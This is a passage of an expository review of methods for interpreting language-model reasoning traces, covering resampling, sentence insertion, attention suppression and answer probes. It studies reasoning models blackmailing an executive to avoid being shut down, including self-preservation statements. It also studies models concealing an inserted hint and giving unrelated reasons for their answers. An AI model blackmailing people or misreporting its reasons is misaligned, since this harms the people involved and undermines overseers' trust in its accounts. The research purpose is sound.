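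The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this behaviour, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggestions to consider an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

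Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

The researchers also classified what happened immediately around each insertion, using the 128 characters before it and the 128 after. The model could continue as before, acknowledge the sentence without changing its plan, or shift to a different plan:

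| Scenario and response | Sentence from another model | Handwritten sentence | Same model, other context | Resampled (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 26.1% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 9.7% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 64.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 25.7% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 3.8% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
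| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 70.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences about half as often as the others. Most of the difference came from the model acknowledging them more often, since it changed its plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often. In the whistleblowing scenario, it changed its plan 9 to 17 points more often.

Changing the model's plan at one step also doesn't always change the outcome. In one trace, after the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model stops thinking about Kyle's passcode and instead plans to tell his colleagues about his behaviour so that they remove him. This counts as a plan shift, but the new plan still exploits the affair. Such cases may explain why handwritten sentences shifted the plan about 65 percent of the time but barely affected the rate of blackmail.

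The final outcomes are better evidence for the on-policy method, but selection may exaggerate its advantage. A model is more likely to express doubt where its earlier reasoning gives it grounds to, so on-policy doubts are available mainly at points where the plan may already be easy to overturn. Macar and colleagues got similar results at randomly chosen positions, but the problem remains because the model still has to produce a suitable sentence there. A stricter comparison would insert handwritten sentences only at positions where the model also produced on-policy ones.

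The local results also look different in mathematics. On problems from the MATH dataset, resampled sentences had no local effect 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also shifted the plan more often, 65 percent of the time compared with 55 percent for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. "Check the units digit again" makes sense in many solutions, whereas an objection to a blackmail plan has to address that particular plan. Results from off-policy edits are therefore more unreliable for some tasks than for others.

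### Ideas that return after removal

If we replace a sentence with one that has a different meaning, the model can still express the original idea later. Counterfactual importance then compares rollouts that contain the idea with other rollouts, most of which also contain it.

Suppose that 80 percent of rollouts end in blackmail if the model identifies the affair as leverage, and 30 percent if it never does. A researcher deletes the sentence that identifies the affair as leverage, but the idea returns in nine of ten rollouts, so the blackmail rate falls only to 75 percent. The KL divergence between the blackmail outcomes with and without the sentence is 0.007 nats. Between the original rollouts and those that never mention the idea, it is 0.58 nats, about 80 times as much.

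Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns with a score they call resilience:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Convert the sentences into vectors and find the new sentence most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has returned. Add one to the score, cut just before that sentence, and resample again.
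4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

If an idea has the same chance r of returning after each removal, its average score is r/(1 − r), ignoring the maximum. An average score of 1 means a 50 percent chance of returning, and an average score of 4 means an 80 percent chance.

The same resampling provides the rollouts for a second measure, counterfactual++ importance:

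D(A′ᵢ given Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i ‖ Aᵢ)

Here Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of a new rollout, and the other symbols are the same as for counterfactual importance. Counterfactual importance requires only the replacement sentence at position i to differ in meaning from the original, while counterfactual++ importance requires every later sentence to differ from the original too.

### Does self-preservation drive the blackmail?

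Survival seems a natural explanation for the model's behavior in the blackmail scenario, and the traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." To test whether such statements affect the decision, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. They sampled 100 rollouts per sentence and used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the sentences by function.

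Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, with scores of about 1 to 4. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, or a 2 to 4 percentage point change in the blackmail rate if about half of rollouts end in blackmail. Plan-forming sentences scored higher, although ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between categories. Inserting self-preservation statements, on-policy or off-policy, also had almost no effect.

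Under the labelling rules, a sentence that stated a plan with an emphasis on survival counted as self-preservation. If anything, this should have raised the self-preservation score, which makes the result more striking.

But this finding is only about written statements, and a motive can affect what a model does without being written down. Removing a sentence about survival also leaves the emails about the 5 pm wipe in the prompt, so the threat is still there. The effects may also be small because the model was often already very likely to choose blackmail. All the traces had ended in blackmail, and when nearly every rollout ends the same way, no single sentence can make much difference. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

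The high score for planning sentences should be interpreted with more caution, because counterfactual++ importance selects rollouts by what happens later in them. When researchers compare rollouts by their next sentence alone, chance determines which rollout gets which sentence. But whether an idea ever returns depends on everything the model writes afterward, including its decision. A model that decides to accept the shutdown is unlikely to write a blackmail plan, so rollouts without a plan will rarely contain blackmail, even if the planning sentence did not cause the decision. This selection probably exaggerates the effect of planning. It is less of a concern for self-preservation statements, whose measured effect is close to zero despite it.

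### Influence spread over many sentences

Removing one sentence can also give a misleading result if many sentences each have a small effect. Macar and colleagues studied this with the multiple-choice hints described earlier. They chose 40 questions where a hint made DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they selected one trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

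They then transplanted the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. They kept the first sentence of the trace, sampled 100 continuations, and recorded the answers. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This is like activation patching, but it moves text between runs instead of activations. Because the new prompt contains no hint, the hint can only influence the answer through the transplanted sentences.

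The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a large jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact the model recalls or whether it backtracks, and that these changes add up. The 30 percent drop in the frequency of "Wait" fits this explanation, since a model that rechecks less often is less likely to abandon a biased line of thought.

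If a trace raises the probability of the hinted answer from 10 to 90 percent over 40 sentences, each sentence adds an average of 2 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point change near an even split would take almost 10,000 rollouts with the sentence and as many without it. With only 100 of each, every sentence could look irrelevant, even though together they raise the probability by 80 points.

The upward trend alone is weak evidence for the hint's influence. The researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, so that answer's share had to be high by the end, when the trace has almost stated it. An unhinted trace that reached the same wrong answer would also show a rise. Comparing the two would show whether the rise is more gradual or starts earlier with the hint. Averaging over 40 questions can also hide sudden jumps that happen at different points in different traces, although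 the individual curves that the researchers plotted were mostly gradual too.

The study of job applicants gives some independent support to the idea that small effects add up. Remarks that the model made more often about Black women than about white men tended to affect the interview decision somewhat differently, in the direction of the model's known bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). A separate regression suggested that differences in the kinds of remarks made could account for 77.5 percent of the gap between the two groups. That estimate relies on correlations rather than resampling, so it does not establish that the remarks caused the gap.

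### When inserted text works very well

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that off-policy text has little effect. The researchers asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared. They then inserted a reason to omit that item into the model's reasoning. One extreme reason was: "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN. I HATE HUMAN. NO Einstein." A plausible one was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

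The study comprises 45,000 generations, of which 30,000 contained a hint. After each of those 30,000, the researchers also asked the model why it had left the item out:

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Admits extreme hint | Admits plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
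| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. The rates of admission are somewhat too low because they include runs where the item was still on the list, so the model had no omission to explain.

The extreme hint is about as off-policy as text can be, yet it removed Einstein from most lists. This result most likely differs from the blackmail study's because Hao and colleagues' hints name an item and contain an instruction to omit it. "But I'm not sure" doesn't specify an outcome, so the model can accept the doubt and still return to its plan.

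The tasks also differ in how strongly other information counts against the edit. A list of famous scientists can leave out Einstein without being wrong, and another scientist can easily take his place. In the blackmail scenario, a long series of emails still supports the original plan after the insertion. The evidence against the edit is stronger still in a mathematics problem, where a false step conflicts with facts that the model can check.

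An insertion's explicitness appears to matter more than how natural it sounds. The extreme hint worked better than the plausible one in DeepSeek-R1, and the difference was small in the Qwen models, which suggests that implausibility isn't the main weakness of an insertion. But the extreme hint was also more forceful, since it used "must" instead of "should" and repeated the order at the end. Varying force and plausibility separately would show which matters more.

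A case study by Hao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When DeepSeek-R1 was listing important presidents, they inserted an instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln into the user's message, the system prompt or the model's own reasoning. The model omitted him in all three cases. However, Jeon and colleagues found that a vaguer instruction, to solve a problem differently, helped only when it came from the user.

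The two results are compatible because the experiments test different things. Hao and colleagues show that text in a trace can control the output, so these models don't simply ignore what they have written. Their experiment does not show what caused Einstein to appear in the original lists, because the inserted order replaces the original reasoning. Macar and colleagues try to estimate how much the model's usual sentences contribute to its usual behaviour, so the alternatives need to be sentences the model might write.

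### Where on-policy resampling falls short

The on-policy method works only if the model produces suitable alternatives. If the model expresses an ethical concern at a certain point in 1 of 100 attempts, a researcher needs to sample about 300 sentences for a 95 percent chance of finding one, or about 3,000 if the rate is 1 in 1,000. This is many samples, but sampling single sentences takes far less compute than sampling whole rollouts. The few sentences that pass the filter may also share unusual wording, so their effect may not be typical of sentences that express the same idea.

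Like counterfactual importance, the method relies on a median similarity threshold to decide when two sentences mean the same thing. A statement and its negation can have similar sentence vectors, so the method might count "I should not threaten Kyle" as a return of the idea of threatening him.

Resilience is especially sensitive to the threshold, because it depends on the best match anywhere in the rest of the trace. If an unrelated sentence has a 2 percent chance of passing the threshold by accident, then in a continuation of 50 such sentences, at least one will pass 64 percent of the time. The idea will therefore often seem to return when it has not. Longer continuations make this more likely.

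Common vocabulary could have a similar effect. A sentence about sending Kyle an email closely resembles many others in a trace about Kyle's emails, while a declaration about survival closely resembles fewer. Some of the difference in resilience between planning and self-preservation may therefore reflect wording rather than how persistently the model returns to an idea. People or a separate language model could judge a sample of the matches to estimate how often this happens.

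If a model would never produce a thought by itself, researchers have no on-policy version of that thought to test. They can still insert the text to see whether the model follows it, which helps them judge how the model would respond if someone tampered with its reasoning.

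## Can a long trace be reduced to the few steps that matter?

Resampling every sentence of an average trace takes about 30 million tokens, and nobody can trace the circuits behind every word. If a few steps determined the outcome and researchers could find them with little computation, they could resample or trace circuits at only those steps. Several studies show that large parts of a trace can be removed without changing the answer, but the studies use different removal methods and don't always identify the same steps as important.

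### What a good reduction must do

Suppose a researcher claims that 10 of a trace's 144 sentences explain why the model answered 19. The claim should pass three tests:

1. Sufficiency: given only these 10 sentences, the model still answers 19 about as often as with the whole trace.
2. Necessity: without them, it answers 19 much less often.
3. Stability: in other traces sampled for the same problem, steps with the same content have similar effects.

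A reduction can pass one test and still explain very little. The sentence "So the number has 19 bits" is sufficient because the model can copy the answer from it, but it doesn't show how the model found the answer. Deleting a step can also change the answer simply because the remaining text makes no sense. If a model solves a problem by algebra in half of its traces and by checking cases in the other half, a perfect reduction of one algebra trace explains only half of its successes. Most studies apply one or two of these tests.

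### How rare are consequential steps?

Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts per step to estimate each step's advantage, meaning how much it changes the chance of the trace's final answer. They pooled neighbouring steps to find sudden changes. They call a step consequential if a detected change exceeds 10 percentage points with at least 95 percent probability and the data place the change at that particular step. Their software detected 17,310 changes. Of these, 7,563 met both criteria, with a median size of about 31 points.

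Consequential steps are rare. They made up 1.8 percent of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off, and about 0.5 percent with it on. The 731 thinking traces contained roughly 620 consequential steps, an average of less than one per trace, although a typical thinking trace on the AIME competition problems has about 300 steps.

The labels are reliable: when the researchers selected steps using half of the rollouts, 97 to 99 percent of those steps held up in the other half. Only 10 to 36 percent did when steps were flagged by testing each one separately. But this check measures the same trace twice, so it does not show that the same idea would matter in another trace.

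Jumps are rare partly because the definition excludes changes below 10 points and changes that build up over several steps. It also excludes about a quarter of the large changes, because the data didn't tie them to a single step. In simulated thinking traces, the method found 96 percent of 30-point jumps but only 54 percent of 15-point jumps. So very large jumps do seem to be rare, but there could be many smaller ones.

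A trace can also contain only so many large jumps, because the advantages of all its steps add up to the total change in the chance of the final answer. If that chance starts at 40 percent and ends at 100, two jumps of 30 points can account for the whole increase. If it starts at 95 percent, no step can raise it by more than 5 points unless an earlier step lowered it. This helps explain why, with thinking off, the hard AIME problems almost always produced at least one consequential step, while easier problems often produced none.

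Sorting steps by function only slightly narrows the search for the ones that matter. As described earlier, Bogdan and colleagues and Du and colleagues rank the types of step differently. Du and colleagues' ranking for correct thinking traces also varies with the problems: uncertainty management ranked first on AIME, and computation ranked first on school word problems. With thinking off, uncertainty management and self-checking ranked highest in correct traces. In wrong traces, the step that most often mattered was the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end.

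Uncertainty management is the only type of step near the top of all the rankings for correct traces, but a trace reduced to its expressions of doubt would still include many steps that have no effect. In the geometry trace described earlier, one remark changed the chance of the final answer by 42 points, while a similar remark didn't change it at all.

### Can a reader pick them out?

If wording revealed which steps matter, researchers could skip the rollouts. Du and colleagues tested this with four Qwen models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They used the models as judges, giving them the question, the right answer, the whole trace and one selected step, and asking them to estimate that step's advantage. They also trained versions of the same models, called critics, on traces with measured values.

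A perfect score is impossible because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and are therefore noisy. To estimate the highest realistic score, or noise ceiling, the researchers ranked the steps using half of the rollouts and checked that ranking against labels from the other half. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is high if most of the steps near the top are consequential. Random guessing scores about 0.02, the best judge scored 0.065, and the ceiling is about 0.6.

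The critics did much better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows how many of the top 0.5 percent of steps in their rankings were really consequential, for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off:

| Problems | Final answer | Critics' precision | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | Right | 8–16% | 72% |
| From the same sources as the training data | Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
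| From a new source | Right | 18–29% | 56% |
| From a new source | Wrong | 55–72% | 61–62% |

A critic can therefore often find where a trace goes wrong, but it seldom finds the step that makes a trace succeed. Some of its success on wrong traces may be trivial, because the consequential step there is often the statement of the answer, which is easy to recognize. On thinking traces, the critics' average precision was only 0.04 to 0.07, with a ceiling of about 0.3.

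Larger critics did little better than smaller ones, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text contains little usable information about which steps matter in correct traces. But the training data came from at most 150 problems, so a lack of varied examples could also explain the small difference.

### Following the model's attention

The model's attention might be a better guide to which sentences matter than their wording. Bogdan and colleagues reasoned that later sentences may attend most to the sentences they depend on. For each attention head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, excluding its nearest neighbours. Some heads focus on a few sentences. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far above the rest, and called the heads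 with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

The heads' kurtosis scores were fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The 16 heads with the most concentrated attention also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so most of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

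Receiver heads attend most to sentences that do planning, uncertainty management or self-checking, and very little to computation. This partly matches the resampling results, although self-checking had fairly low counterfactual importance. The match is much weaker for individual sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences as measured by resampling. The correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces, so it is probably real, but a researcher who kept only the sentences these heads attend to most would miss many that resampling identifies.

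A sentence's position also affects its score. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so later tokens divide their attention among more sentences. If every token in a 144-sentence trace spread its attention evenly, sentence 10 would receive more than twice as much attention, on average, as sentence 100. Tokens also tend to attend more to recent text, which favours late sentences because all the text after them is close by. Bogdan and colleagues have no reason to think these effects cancel out. They found no sign that position invalidates their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out near neighbours. If a sentence's effect on later text also depends on its position, some of the 0.22 correlation could come from position alone.

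Bogdan and colleagues also switched receiver heads off while the model solved 32 problems. Removing 128 of the model's 1,920 heads made no clear difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy from 64 to 28 percent, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37 percent. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the difference appears only when more than a quarter of the model's heads are gone. They suggest that long traces give the model many opportunities to correct the damage. The experiment tests the heads, not the sentences they attend to.

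### Suppressing attention to one sentence

Attention suppression tests sentences more directly. Bogdan and colleagues keep the text fixed, block all later tokens from attending to one sentence in every layer and head, and measure how much the model's predictions change at each later token. They average these changes over the tokens of each later sentence to get the blocked sentence's direct effect on that sentence. A full analysis needs one extra forward pass per sentence. For an average trace, this means processing about 600,000 tokens, compared with generating 30 million for resampling.

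The results of blocking sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the sentence-to-sentence effects from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also includes indirect effects and has sampling noise. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from noise without knowing how well a second round of resampling would agree with the first. Blocking a sentence also puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

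In the trace for the question about the bits of 66666, suppression links sentence 12, which proposes checking the answer of 20, to sentence 43, which states the conflicting answer of 19, and to sentence 66, which suggests leading zeros as the explanation. It also links the first calculation of the decimal value to the later decision to check it. These links make sense, but none of the links the researchers list involves sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal and has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Sentence 13 matters because it leads the model to write the calculation, and suppression can miss this because it measures only effects within a fixed text.

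### When the answer settles

Another approach keeps the trace up to the point where the model settles on an answer and cuts the rest. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for this point in traces from three open models. They stopped each trace after each sentence in turn, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

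The boundary often comes early. On average, gemma-4-26B reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Much of the text after the boundary is hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer seldom changes again.

The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95 percent of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20 percent of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61 percent. When they changed half of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 72 percent of runs for changes after the boundary and 27 percent for changes before it.

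This comparison is biased toward finding that late text is unimportant. In the runs with late changes, the model could still read the whole correct derivation, whereas in the runs with early changes it had no later text in which to detect an error. Even so, changing half of the late numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, so what the model writes after the boundary affects some of its answers.

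In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence that some late text is dispensable. They used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the right answer at each step, and looked for steps where the trace and this estimate disagreed but the estimate barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace at one of these steps than when they cut it at a random step. This second result is weaker evidence, because these steps may come later on average, so cutting there would leave more of the reasoning in place.

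The boundary may come later than the step that decided the outcome, because a plan has little effect on forced answers until the model has carried it out. In the problem about bits, the boundary would probably fall near sentence 41, where 19 first appears, rather than at sentence 13.

A forced answer may also look settled only because the later text in the trace under study happened to confirm it. A check in another rollout from the same point might overturn it. Resampling from the boundary would show how often this happens, and Scalena and colleagues name sampling as a natural extension of their method.

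They do report, encouragingly, that separate traces for the same problem pass through many of the same wrong answers. A trace often settles temporarily on other answers before its final one. In gpt-oss-20b traces for the same MATH-500 problem, the typical overlap between these sets of temporary answers was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets.

### Probes that detect a settled answer

Forcing an answer after every sentence is slow, so researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B would eventually choose. Probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, but those that learned which earlier tokens to weight most heavily did much better. The researchers compared these better probes with forced answers and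 with another language model that read the text so far and reported any answer the trace had settled on.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at about the same rate as the model that read the text, but for GPT-OSS the rates matched less closely. Stopping once a probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

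Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in traces where the probes also showed large shifts. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether they happened at the same steps as those shifts. A "Wait" therefore suggests that the model was undecided at some point in the trace, but doesn't show where it changed course.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that a problem's difficulty largely determines how early the answer settles, whereas Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. The findings may differ because Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and the answers to those problems are the most likely to settle at once.

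Scalena and colleagues trained probes on MATH-500 to detect whether the current answer was temporary or final. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the first sign of a final answer saved 39 percent of tokens and kept 89 percent of the original accuracy, which fell from about 80 to 71 percent. Waiting for five such signs in a row saved 26 percent of tokens and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent while saving only 6 percent of tokens.

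These probes can help shorten a trace, but they don't identify the few steps that matter. If a boundary falls halfway through a 4,208-token trace, the researcher still has to explain about 2,100 tokens, including any abandoned approaches.

### Deleting lookahead from a plan

Removing text from the middle of a trace could shorten it further. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with traces from models playing a board game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 grid. The models write out possible moves, the opponent's replies and their own next moves. These form a tree in which each branch starts with one candidate move.

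The researchers used a language model to label each paragraph by the branch it belonged to and how many moves ahead it looked. They then deleted selected paragraphs, gave the edited trace back to the player and had it choose a move at once, at temperature 0. They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision, so that the model could not copy its earlier choice. The table shows how often the move changed for each of three models:

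| Text deleted | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Same, with paragraphs about the player's immediate move restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Same, with deeper paragraphs also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1 percent of the time. The model would also nearly always choose the same move without the largest rejected branch, or without most of the deeper lookahead. But removing everything about the chosen move often changed the choice.

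This is a good test of what the model needs in the text when it chooses, but a weaker test of what led to the choice. Suppose the model looks three moves ahead, finds a win and writes "So (2,4) is strong." That sentence mentions only the immediate move, so the procedure can restore it without the lookahead behind it. The model then picks the same move, even though it might not have written that sentence without the lookahead. Deletion holds the later text fixed, so it misses the effect that the lookahead had on the choice through that text. Resampling from just before the lookahead would include this effect.

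Chen and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on deletion. They fitted two simple models of decision-making to the moves of 13 language models. The shallow model scored each candidate move by the position right after it, and the deep model passed values back from the deepest positions in the tree. The shallow model predicted the moves better for every language model. If the language models had relied on their lookahead, their choices should have followed the deep model's values more closely.

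The result does not hold fully for every model. With a more general way of scoring positions, the best fit gave deeper positions some weight for DeepSeek-V3.2 and both versions of GPT-OSS-120B. The study also covers only one game, and its traces are unusually easy to divide into branches.

### Where reduction fails

Some traces have no small set of important steps. The misleading hints described earlier, for example, seem to work through many small changes. Du and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B reached a wrong answer in thinking mode, its chance of giving that answer rose gradually in 59 percent of traces and suddenly in 24 percent. "Gradually" means only that no single step accounted for half of the rise. A trace with four jumps of 20 points would count as gradual, yet a researcher could still reduce the trace to those four steps.

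This is consistent with the sharp boundaries in forced answers. A series of small choices may slowly make one answer more likely, while the forced answer changes only when the model finishes the calculation.

A trace can also contain more than one sufficient route to its answer. Suppose a calculation and a later check by another method would each lead to the right answer 90 percent of the time, independently of each other. With both in the trace, the model succeeds 99 percent of the time. Removing either one lowers this by only 9 points, too little to count as consequential by Du and colleagues' definition, but removing both could lower it far more. Since either route is sufficient without the other, there is no single correct reduction. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle such cases. Testing every pair of sentences in a 144-sentence trace would take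 10,296 experiments, about 70 times as many as testing each sentence alone, and could still miss cases where a trace contains three routes.

Routine steps cause the opposite problem, because a reduction based on advantage would delete steps like the reliable multiplication described earlier, and the remaining steps might not be sufficient. The experiment with altered numbers suggests that this matters in practice. Changing a fifth of the numbers before the boundary changed 39 percent of the answers, and many of the changed numbers probably belonged to calculations that the model would have got right in nearly every rollout.

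A few steps with high advantage may still be enough to explain why one run succeeded where others failed. But explaining how the model calculated its answer also requires the routine steps, which may make up much of the trace.
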